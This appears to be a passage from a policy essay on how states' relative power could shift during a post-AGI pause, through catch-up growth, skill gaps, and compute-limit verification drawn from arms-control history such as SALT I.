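Followers may also fall far behind before they start to catch up, because the same delay in putting AI to productive use leaves a larger gap when growth is accelerating. Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026) compares this to the Tour de France, where two riders thirty seconds apart are much further apart on a fast descent than on the flat, even if they pedal equally hard.

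The delay comes from costs. In Latham-Proença's model, which underlies the comparison, a business gives a task to a machine once the machine is cheaper than a person. Coefficient Giving imagines a robot that costs $50,000 a year to own and run. In Seattle it replaces a worker who costs $65,000, so the employer saves money. In Lilongwe, the capital of Malawi, a worker costs $2,000. Poor countries also pay more to borrow and often lack reliable electricity or existing factories that a robot could slot into. If machine costs halve every h years, and the ratio of machine costs to labour costs is w times worse than at the frontier, the delay is

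D = h × log₂(w).

With costs that halve every three years and a ratio ten times worse, the poorer country automates each task about ten years later.

Let b(t) be the extra growth that automation gives the frontier in year t. A country that adopts D years late has missed the most recent D years of that extra growth, so its income is lower than that of an otherwise identical early adopter by a factor of

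exp(total of b over the last D years).

This total rises while b is rising. In Latham-Proença's central scenario, b climbs along an S-shaped curve to 16 percentage points over 15 years, and the late adopter's delay, D, is ten years. The early adopter is only 4 percent richer after five years, but 40 percent richer after ten. Its income is 2.7 times the late adopter's by year 15 and 4.4 times by year 20. The ratio stops growing in year 25, at 4.95.

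#### What a freeze does to the gap

The effect of a freeze depends on why the follower is late. If it needs time to install machines it can already afford, it will finish installing them during the freeze and get the same extra growth as the leader. The ratio then settles at exp(bD), with b fixed at its value on the day of the freeze, so an early freeze would leave a much smaller gap than a late one.

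But if the follower is waiting for machines to become cheaper, a freeze could stop it from catching up. New designs no longer bring costs down, so a robot that isn't worth its cost in Lilongwe when the freeze begins may never be worth it there. The table applies Latham-Proença's equations to both cases, which the original model does not cover.

| Freeze begins in | Final income ratio if the follower finishes automating | Gap in annual growth if the follower's automation stops too |
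|---|---|---|
| Year 5 | 1.3 | 2.4 points |
| Year 10 | 2.8 | 10.2 points |
| Year 15 | 4.95 | 13.6 points |
| Year 20 | 4.95 | 5.8 points |
| Year 25 | 4.95 | None |

The worst date is year 15, when the leader has just finished automating and the follower has barely begun.

The last column exaggerates the danger over long periods. Mass production would keep making robots somewhat cheaper, and rising wages would make them more attractive. A government that wanted power could also install robots at a loss. Where the leader still needs people for some tasks, as in years 5 and 10, its extra growth would eventually fade. Still, the usual hope that a frozen frontier lets everyone catch up depends on followers being able to afford what they copy.

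Even the 4.95-fold gap could close if growth later ended for everyone. If both economies hit equal energy limits, the late adopter would reach its limit ten years after the early one and catch up. Coefficient Giving also considers a future where poorer countries outgrow the frontier while growth stays high everywhere, but thinks this would require growth to come from ideas that anyone can copy for free, rather than from machines, which have owners and cost money.

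A ten-year delay may be too long for rival great powers. Latham-Proença's scenario treats China as part of the frontier and applies the delay to poorer countries. The income ratio would settle at 1.4 with a two-year delay and at 1.2 with a one-year delay.

### Countries that never finish adopting

All of this assumes that late adopters eventually use the technology as much as early ones do. Latham-Proença relies on research by the economists Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri, who traced the spread of 25 technologies across 139 countries. New technologies now reach slow adopters much sooner than they once did. The gap between fast and slow adopters was about six years for the internet and eight for mobile phones. But once a technology has arrived, non-Western countries have on average used it only 47 percent as intensively as Western ones. This gap in intensity has widened over two centuries,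 and Comin and Mestieri attribute most of the income divergence since the mid-1800s to it. Mali's income per head was about a fifth of Britain's in 1800 and is about a twenty-fifth today.

Unlike a delay, a lasting shortfall in use lowers the growth rate a country eventually reaches. If the follower automates only three-quarters of the tasks that the frontier does, its growth in Latham-Proença's model rises to 12.1 percent instead of 18. The ratio of the frontier economy's size to the follower's then doubles about every 12 years.

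In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that great powers rise by spreading a general-purpose technology, such as electricity, through their whole economies faster than their rivals, whether or not they invented it. Germany led the world in chemistry in the late nineteenth century, but the United States became the leading economy by spreading machine tools and interchangeable parts across industries, with large numbers of ordinary engineers to do the work. According to ChinaTalk's *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, Ding finds that China is much worse at spreading technology than people usually think, and in an interview with The Wire China, Ding says the United States is better at it.

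Ding's history applies only partly to a pause, because the many ordinary engineers would be AI systems, and any state with enough computers could run as many as it needed. A government could still waste them, for example by protecting state companies from competition or by refusing to let AI systems make decisions that officials prefer to make themselves.

### What current adoption figures show

Microsoft publishes the most detailed international figures on AI use. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company estimates the share of working-age people who use AI tools, starting from anonymised data on its own products and adjusting for access to devices. In these estimates, use correlates strongly with national income.

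The table combines Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report 2025 H2* (2026) and *AI Diffusion Report 2026 Q1* (2026) with figures for the latest quarter from a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). The Global North here broadly means the richer countries.

| Period | Global North | Global South | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 points | 1.75 |
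| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 points | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 points | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 points | 1.78 |

The gap between North and South has grown in percentage points every time, while the ratio has hardly changed. At its recent pace, the South would reach the North's early 2025 level in late 2028, a delay of about three and a half years. That is much shorter than Latham-Proença's ten years, but the figures count everyone who has used a generative AI product equally, whether they used it to redesign a factory or to write a birthday message.

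They are also a poor guide to power. The United States ranks only 21st, at 33.0 percent, while the United Arab Emirates leads at 73.3 percent, according to the Thai news service RYT9. If Ding is right about American diffusion, the country's advantage must lie in how its businesses use AI. Business use can vary widely within a single country. *AI adoption accelerates, but major gaps between businesses and generations* (Gibson, 2026) reports an OECD finding that AI use is over twice as common among large firms as among firms in general.

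Some apparent differences in skill are really differences in hardware. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that one of China's largest AI data centres, Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than the American company Nvidia, and its best chips do less computation with the same electricity. This comparison covers only two sites, but the United States also has a large lead in Epoch AI's figures for total capacity.

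Inefficient chips are a modest handicap while energy is cheap, because a state can build more power stations. Once energy is the limit, a state whose chips use twice the electricity for the same computation gets half as much computing from its share of the energy. This gap would close over time if a freeze let Huawei copy Nvidia's best permitted designs, but it would become permanent if the freeze forbade each company to improve on its own existing chips.

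### Armies with similar weapons

Skill in war has varied even more than skill in business. Biddle (2006) argues in *Military Power* that since 1900 the way armies use their weapons has mattered more than the weapons themselves or the size of the economy behind them. By 1914, firepower had made crossing open ground in large groups suicidal. The armies that coped best learned to spread out, hide, and fire to keep the enemy's heads down. They let small units move on their own initiative and had infantry, tanks and artillery support one another. They also kept reserves and defended in depth.

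Biddle calls this combination the modern system. Armies that master it lose much less to new weapons, so fights between two such armies have changed surprisingly little over the century. Other armies have become steadily easier to destroy, which has widened the gap between the two groups. This could be a problem for a pause, because allowing states to own the same weapons would not make their armies equally strong.

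The obstacles to using technology skillfully are partly political. Biddle writes that the modern system requires painful political and social trade-offs. For example, a ruler who fears a coup may not want junior officers who think for themselves. AI commanders would solve the problem of training, since a state could copy a good one, but the same ruler might trust independent machines even less than independent officers. Biddle's theory covers conventional land wars and leaves out nuclear weapons, so we can't infer from it that a skilled state would dare to attack a nuclear-armed one.

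Fighting skill is also very hard to judge in peacetime. Biddle finds that the standard measures of military capability predict the outcomes of wars no better than a coin flip. Before the 1991 Gulf War, the most accurate public forecast of American casualties was more than double the actual number, and some official projections were more than 200 times the actual number. During a pause, two governments could agree on every number in an inspector's report and still disagree about who would win a war, and Fearon's argument for a peaceful settlement depends on rough agreement about who would win.

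### Time for the best institutions to win

A long freeze would make institutional differences matter more if Assadi is right that rapid technological change protects uncompetitive practices. For example, many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, which Assadi thinks makes them less competitive. They can keep these restrictions, even if they are a mistake, partly because nobody has had centuries to exploit them. Biologists call it a selective sweep when a useful gene spreads until it replaces the alternatives, and Assadi thinks the same could happen to institutions once technology stops changing.

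A sweep could take several centuries. Suppose a way of running an economy adds 1.25 percentage points to annual growth, as the 10 percent skill advantage did, and the states that use it start with 1 percent of world output. If nobody copies them, they will produce half of world output after about 370 years. That is far longer than the intervals between recent technological revolutions, but well within a pause of centuries.

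When one state has institutions that use the same technology more efficiently, the effect on the balance of power depends on whether other states copy them. If they do, selection for efficient institutions makes states more alike and their growth rates converge. This favors peace but reduces the variety of societies that MacAskill wants the pause to protect. If they refuse, perhaps because the efficient institution is cruel or conflicts with their religion, they keep their way of life but slowly become weaker relative to states that adopt it.

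### Limiting skill, or sharing it

A rule against good administration would be absurd and unenforceable. Training is easier to define, and states have tried to restrict it. After the First World War, the Treaty of Versailles limited the German army to 100,000 men and abolished its General Staff. Germany kept most of the staff's work going under another name, trained its soldiers to lead a larger army later, and secretly practised with tanks and aircraft in the Soviet Union. In 1940 that army's successor defeated France, which had at least as many tanks.

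Limits on large exercises have worked better because the exercises are visible. Under the Vienna Document, an agreement among European and other states, a member may hold only one exercise with more than 40,000 troops every three years. Digital soldiers could escape such a limit by training in simulations, because an inspector outside the data centre would see nothing unusual.

Sharing know-how looks more promising, especially before a gap has opened. In Latham-Proença's scenario, cutting the delay from ten years to two would reduce the final income ratio from 4.95 to 1.4. Coefficient Giving estimates that each year of faster adoption would be worth about $42.6 trillion in present value to low- and middle-income countries outside China. A leading state might fund some of this sharing to reassure its neighbours, but would have less reason to help a serious rival.

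Countries would need more than instructions. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) concludes that countries have to adapt imported AI tools to local languages, data and institutions. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* lists electricity, internet connections, skills and management among the obstacles. AI advisers could supply much of the skill and some of the management, but the country providing them could withdraw them or quietly make them worse. A recipient would be safer running its own copies on its own computers.

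The International Atomic Energy Agency already offers help with civilian nuclear power in exchange for restraint on weapons, but an earlier case shows the risk of such help. In 1974, India tested a nuclear explosive made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Canada then stopped its nuclear cooperation with India, but it could not take back what Indian engineers had learned.

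## Which sources an agreement can limit and which escape it

An agreement can limit a source of power only if four conditions hold. Rivals must be able to detect a gain while it is small, and measure it in a unit they all accept. The limit must leave states free to study and argue about the future, since that is the purpose of the pause. And if a state breaks the limit, the others must have time to respond before it becomes too strong to stop.

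| Source of power | Can rivals see the gain? | Is there a unit they could accept? | Can states limit it and still reflect? | Is there time to answer a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinvestment with frozen technology | Yes | Roughly, through energy use | Yes, but they give up growth | Usually years or decades |
| Digital minds | Only the computers | Computing capacity | Yes, at a cost to the minds | Yes, unless hardware stands idle |
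| Resource capture | Yes | Power collected | Yes | Only in the first few doublings |
| Permitted research | Rarely | No | No | Often not |
| Unequal skill | Only through its results | No | No | There is no breach to answer |

Resource capture is the source best suited to limits by agreement, provided states act early. Collecting enough sunlight to matter takes an enormous structure in open space, which rivals could hardly miss. A limit also wouldn't hinder deliberation, since states can think about ethics without the Sun's output. But if the number of machines in space doubles every year, a head start of a few years could give the leader most of the resources, so states would have to agree on a ceiling before anyone started building.

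Reinvestment is almost as easy to see. Satellites can observe a country's power stations, mines and ports even if its government falsifies the national accounts. A freeze would also make energy use a better guide to output than it is today, because machines of the same design need about the same energy for the same job. The effects of a breach also build up slowly. If one state saves 30 percent of its output and another saves 25 percent, the ratio of their outputs usually takes decades to double.

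Limiting reinvestment would slow growth in the whole economy. This is an example of the dilemma that *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes, in which states want to limit a technology's military uses without losing its civilian benefits. People could reflect without the extra growth, but many would resent the limit, and their governments would have to keep it for centuries.

An agreement can limit digital minds only by limiting the computers they run on. Inspectors cannot watch a mind copy itself, and states may never agree on what counts as one mind, but inspectors can look for data centres, which take up space and draw power. Rivals would have months or years of warning if a state had to build more data centres, but only days if it already had idle computers.

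Research fails all four tests in most cases. Inspectors can find a high-containment laboratory, but ideas have no unit of measurement, and one short proof may matter more than ten thousand others. The pause also needs research to continue, and a secret result in code-breaking can give a state an advantage the day someone finds it. Skill is even harder to limit, because a state doesn't violate an agreement by doing something well, such as running its railways.

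### How inspectors could count computers

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, written to stop anyone from building superintelligence, sets out in detail how states could check computing capacity. Within 120 days, each country would register every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, Nvidia chips made for AI data centres, and place it in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s together cost about $500,000 in 2025. The country would update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. Inspectors would have to watch it destroy old chips, since a chip listed as scrap might otherwise be used in a secret data centre.

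New chips are easier to track because so few companies can make them. Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines they require, and two or three companies dominate high-bandwidth memory. Inspectors could therefore follow AI chips from the factory to a declared site. This advantage might not last through a long pause, because China already has its own supply chain and other countries would have centuries to build theirs.

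The draft treaty bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requires American and Chinese inspectors to approve any above 10²². Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach the lower figure and two years to reach the higher one, so a hidden cluster just under the size limit would be little use for large-scale training. Inspectors could check what registered chips are doing by installing cameras, measuring power, heat and network traffic, and rerunning some of the declared work to see whether the results match. They could also require slow cables between chips, which would allow a company to serve its customers but not to train a new model, because training with 2025 methods needs much faster connections than running a finished model.

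A deliberative pause after AGI would need a different emphasis because states would gain power mostly by using existing AI systems. Scher and colleagues think it is much harder to check what an existing system is being used for than whether someone is training a new one. A limit meant to preserve the balance of power can avoid this problem by counting all chips, regardless of what they are used for.

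Such a limit can also work despite some cheating. Scher and colleagues think sites with 100,000 H100s are easy to find and sites with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and think the search may become quite difficult below 100. One missed site could make a ban on superintelligence fail. But if an agreement allows two states computing power equal to 100 million H100s each, a secret site with 1,000 would add only 0.001 percent to a state's total. A state would need 10,000 such sites to gain 10 percent, and if each independently had a 0.1 percent chance of exposure in a year, inspectors would almost certainly find at least one that year.

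A state that suspected a secret site could ask for a challenge inspection. The host would have to open the site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. But the council that approves these inspections would at first consist of the United States and China, and it would act by consensus, so either could block an inspection of itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which Scher and colleagues took as their model, lets an inspection go ahead unless three-quarters of its council votes to stop it, but no country has ever requested a challenge inspection under it.

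Remote monitoring could eventually replace many inspectors. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that secure monitoring features inside chips would take two to five years to develop, and they saw no significant progress in the year after it was published. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, describes six largely independent methods, including security features in chips, separate devices attached to them, and whistleblower programmes. A cheater would have to get past all six, though engineers have yet to build or thoroughly test many of the devices.

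These methods work because chips are physical objects that come from a few factories and have serial numbers. An algorithm has no serial number, and someone can copy it without removing anything from the original site. Good management is also hard to detect by inspection, since a well-run port can have the same cranes as a badly run one. The draft treaty's interviews with researchers are practical only while there are few researchers, perhaps 5,000 at the top AI companies.

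### When inspection helps an attacker

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) argues that states seldom limit their weapons, even when doing so would save them a lot of money, because inspections can expose their military weaknesses. Letting inspectors in allows a state to prove that it is honest, which addresses the fear of cheating usually blamed for the lack of agreements. But an inspector who checks a base for banned missiles also learns where its defences are weak. A deal therefore has to be transparent enough to reveal cheating but not so transparent that the inspecting state would rather use what it has learned to attack.

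In their model, λ is the chance that a secret build-up succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other state detects one that has not yet succeeded. The build-up costs k. G is how much better off success would leave the cheat than punishment would, S is what the deal saves both states together, and δ is the discount factor. A deal can deter cheating only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k.

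A second condition limits how much inspection can improve the inspecting state's prospects in war. The table applies both conditions to two evenly matched states that share a prize worth 1 a month. War would destroy a fifth of the prize, and a successful build-up would guarantee victory. k is 0.1, and δ is 0.99 a month.

| Chance that a secret build-up succeeds within a month | Chance of detection needed each month | Highest chance of victory the inspecting state can have |
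|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 73% |
| 10% | 11% | 70% |
| 30% | 42% | 60% |

The middle column applies if inspectors learn nothing else of military value. If they learn as much as the last column allows, the required chances of detection rise to about 9, 19 and 59 percent. Faster build-ups therefore require more intrusive inspection but reduce how much military information it can safely reveal, which is another reason to limit computers instead of minds.

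Coe and Vaynman's historical cases fit the argument well. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The office that concealed the programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, so inspecting it would have exposed his security arrangements to the United States, which was trying to overthrow him. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which took years to build in open shipyards where spies could count them. They failed to limit aircraft, partly because Britain feared that inspectors would see how little military equipment it had.

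The United States and the Soviet Union worked around the problem in their 1987 ban on intermediate-range missiles. American negotiators first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised they could not accept Soviet inspectors in their own most sensitive factories. The final treaty allowed narrower inspections. At one missile factory, a sensor could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of other missiles.

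A data centre during the pause might be more like Saddam's security office than a shipyard, because the same computers could run a state's factories, air defences and military planning, and a register of their locations would also be a list of targets. Scher and colleagues see an advantage in registered, concentrated chips being easier to disable if a country broke the treaty, but a country whose workforce ran on those chips would have good reason to see this as a disadvantage.

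Coe and Vaynman suggest that a neutral inspector could help by reporting only whether a state had complied. The draft treaty instead requires its inspectors to pass everything they learn to the United States and China. They could verify a limit on total computing while reporting much less. A sealed meter at each site could record how many chips were running without showing what they did, much as the missile sensor ignored permitted designs. States would still worry about revealing the sites' locations, so they might need to shelter the computers or keep a deterrent that would still work if the computers were lost.

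### Which gains a threat of war could deter

In *Known Unknowns* (2014), the political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argue that states could prevent some shifts in power without a treaty. They point out that most large, rapid shifts come from military investments that governments choose to make. If a rival can see such an investment and would rather fight than let it succeed, the government expects an attack and doesn't invest. War over such an investment therefore requires the rival to be uncertain whether it is being made. A state may hope to finish a secret programme before anyone notices, and its rival, knowing this, may attack on suspicion. The more effective preventive war is, the more it deters states from starting these programmes, and so the more likely it is that a state attacked on suspicion doesn't have one. Debs and Monteiro apply this argument to the American invasion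 of Iraq in 2003.

Two of the five sources could be both deliberate and visible. A state has to decide to build collectors around the Sun or data centres for a billion digital minds, and rivals could watch the construction. If the project would quickly change who would win a war, rivals could credibly threaten to destroy it, and the state might never start building.

Reinvestment is visible, but a threat of war probably would not stop it. Governments can influence how much their countries save, though citizens' patience matters too. More importantly, each year's gain is small. If a state's chance of winning a war equals its share of output, a growth gap of 2.5 percentage points between two equal states lowers the slower one's chance by about 0.6 points in the first year. That is far less than the roughly 4-point loss that could lead a moderately patient state to go to war. A state could therefore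 grow gradually without gaining enough in any one year to provoke an attack. Very patient rivals might threaten war over the whole trend, but they would have to follow through by attacking a country that was only building factories.

Research is a choice that rivals cannot see, which is the dangerous combination in Debs and Monteiro's theory. A government that suspected a rival of secretly developing better weapons might attack without proof, and the rival might be unable to prove to inspectors that it had discovered nothing. Differences in skill are mostly neither chosen nor visible. Threats cannot deter a state from being well governed, and few rivals would notice its advantage in time to make them.

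Coe and Vaynman think Debs and Monteiro treat uncertainty as more fundamental than it is. In principle, Iraq could have proved its innocence by letting inspectors watch every possible site, as American-led investigators did after the invasion. They think uncertainty leads to war only when the inspected state fears that its rival will exploit what inspectors learn. This seems right for factories and computers. But to prove that it was doing no forbidden research, a state would have to let foreigners read everything its scientists and AI systems wrote, which would reveal permitted secrets as well as forbidden ones.

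### How SALT I left warheads free

The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks agreement, SALT I, shows how military power can keep growing when states limit only what is easiest to count. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union froze their numbers of long-range missile launchers for five years. Each side could count the other's silos by satellite, so the agreement needed no inspectors. But it did not limit warheads, and a new technology called MIRV let one missile carry several, each aimed at a different target.

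| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based missile launchers | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Submarine launch tubes at the start | 656 | 740 |
| Most submarine launch tubes allowed | 710 | 950 |
| Missile warheads, by an American official's count in June 1972 | about 5,900 | about 3,700 |

The launcher limits come from the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*. To add submarine tubes, either side had to retire the same number of older launchers. The warhead figures come from a letter by Alexander Haig, deputy to the national security adviser Henry Kissinger, which Kieninger (2016) quotes in *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*. The agreement allowed the Soviet Union more missiles, and Haig defended it by arguing that 1,710 American missiles carried about three and a half warheads each.

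The American lead in MIRVs didn't last. The Soviet Union began deploying its own in 1974 and added about 500 warheads a year to its land-based missiles. The number of warheads on intercontinental weapons had tripled in ten years, according to a Joint Chiefs of Staff posture statement on the 1980s reported by Air & Space Forces Magazine. By 1991 the United States alone deployed more than 10,000 strategic warheads, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Strategic Nuclear Forces* (2020), though this total includes those on bombers.

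In 1969 Gerard Smith, who led the American arms control agency, warned that if some weapons were left unrestricted, "you divert the arms race into the permitted channels". He wanted to ban MIRVs, but the White House and the Pentagon opposed this because they expected the technology to give the United States an advantage. During a pause, the state with the best algorithms might object to research limits for the same reason.

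The race in warheads began before SALT I. The United States started testing MIRVs in 1968, and the Federation of American Scientists' *SALT 1* notes that it had not added missiles since 1967, so it was already improving the missiles it had. The evidence that the agreement made the race worse is weaker than the evidence that it failed to stop it. Still, the Pentagon's own history, the OSD Historical Office's *SALT II*, concludes that the freedom to modernise missiles and add warheads "exacerbated" the arms race. Kieninger agrees that the agreement pushed the Nixon administration to spend more on strategic weapons.

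A limit on missiles with multiple warheads came only in 1979, when SALT II allowed each side 1,320 of them, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*. By then, both sides had been deploying them for years.

### What a limit on computing would reward

Computing capacity is like the number of missile launchers, and the work each chip does is like the number of warheads on each missile. AI labour is roughly the number of chips multiplied by the work per chip. Before a limit, a state can respond to a rival's better algorithm by buying more hardware. If its computing capacity grows by 65 percent a year through chip production alone, it can offset a 10 percent improvement in the rival's algorithms in about ten weeks. Once both states have reached the limit, neither can buy more hardware to offset the other's better algorithms.

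A limit on chips also frees money for research. Suppose a state spends 90 units on chips and 10 on research to make them more productive. If the agreement halves its chip spending and the state moves the savings into research, its research budget rises from 10 to 55. Some of that money would achieve little, but an improvement that wasn't worth funding before the limit might now be the cheapest way to get ahead.

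Better algorithms would also make inspectors' work harder. Scher and colleagues cite a trend in which the computation needed for a given AI capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a task that once took 10,000 chips, enough for intelligence agencies to detect, would take only 100 after a little over four years. After five years, 16 chips, the treaty's threshold, could do what had once required almost 3,900. Inspectors could lower the threshold, but they would eventually have to monitor ordinary people's computers.

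States could require one another to publish new methods. They could also test standard AI systems each year and cut everyone's chip allowance as known methods improved. Neither measure would detect a method that its discoverer kept secret. Some of the weapons that the extra labour might produce would be easier to limit, because a large fleet is visible whether humans or AI designed it. But a state could prepare factories and plans in advance, then build the fleet quickly after leaving the agreement.

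A limit on computing may still be worth having. If hidden research could increase how much work each chip does by at most tenfold, two states with equal computing could differ at most tenfold in the AI labour they get from it. Without the limit, differences in reinvestment could widen the gap beyond tenfold within a century, and it could keep growing. The case for a limit is weaker if states can switch to another source of growth without such a ceiling, like energy from space, so an agreement would have to cover both.

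### Renewing a short pause

In Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia*, MacAskill suggests that states could agree to a short pause and extend it as needed, instead of promising to wait for centuries. The country leading in AI might stop frontier development for a month, then decide it needs another month, and later several more. Or, after AI has reached human level, that country might invite every country to a one-month constitutional convention, where delegates could adopt a temporary constitution for a year and continue negotiating. He thinks a month is far more achievable than centuries, and each decision to extend could draw on better advice from AI.

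Reviews could also catch uneven growth before it became dangerous. In the table, two states start out equal, and one grows 2.5 percentage points faster. The assumptions are again that a state's chance of victory equals its share of output and that war destroys a fifth of the prize.

| Years between reviews | Ratio of outputs at the review | Faster state's chance of victory | Share of the original prize it could expect from war |
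|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.03 | 51% | 41% |
| 5 | 1.13 | 53% | 42% |
| 10 | 1.28 | 56% | 45% |
| 20 | 1.65 | 62% | 50% |
| 50 | 3.49 | 78% | 62% |

Suppose each review requires the faster-growing state to hand over enough to restore equal shares, and refusing means war. For about the first 20 years, that state does better by complying, because half the prize is worth more than it could expect to gain by fighting. After 50 years, it would rather fight. A rising state might therefore make the corrections required by reviews held every five or ten years.

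Regular reviews of the pause accomplish little unless states also correct the uneven gains they find. If states renew the pause every year but let each year's gain stand, a century of renewals produces the same twelvefold gap as a single century-long agreement. The declining state can foresee this from the beginning, so short terms alone do not remove its reason to fight early.

Each renewal also reopens the bargaining. The Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* credits the economist Thomas Schelling with observing that the shared benefits of a deal compete with each side's wish for the best terms. A state that had gained since the last review could refuse to restore equality and demand a larger share. Its rivals might accept, contrary to what the calculation above assumes, because even a bad settlement could be better than a war they would probably lose.

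The talks that followed SALT I went much this way. The Soviet Union had agreed to leave American bombers and submarines based in Europe out of the first agreement, but American officials expected it to raise them again. The Americans wanted to reduce the Soviet advantage in the weight that missiles could carry, which the first agreement had accepted as compensation for the American lead in warheads. SALT I expired in 1977, two years before the two governments signed its successor, and the United States never ratified SALT II. Both countries still said they would observe its limits, until the United States renounced that commitment in 1986. States can thus continue to show restraint for a while after a renewal fails, though perhaps not for as long as a deliberative pause would require.

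Frequent renewals also create more chances to fail. If each renewal had a 99.9 percent chance of success, a pause renewed every month would have about a 30 percent chance of lasting a century, compared with 90 percent for one renewed every year. But longer terms would let more disagreements build up, which would probably lower the chance of success at each renewal. Changes of government could make renewal more or less likely. According to New Books Network's summary of Jane Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), political uncertainty, including leadership changes, can make arms control possible between adversaries.

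Much depends on what happens if states cannot agree. If the pause expires, whichever state expects to do best without it can demand concessions for renewing it. If the pause continues automatically, a state that is gaining under the current terms can block any change to them, but states at least avoid a monthly crisis over renewal. They could combine automatic continuation with a formula, fixed when they sign, that transfers energy or computing allowances away from any state that gains too much. A stronger state could still refuse to give them up, but its rivals would know at once, while the gap was small.

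MacAskill warns that short extensions can also entrench power. A world government secure for ten years might use that time to secure the next 20, and then another 40, which he calls "lock-in escape velocity". A state that grew during each period of a renewable pause could likewise use each renewal to win conditions that helped it grow faster in the next period.
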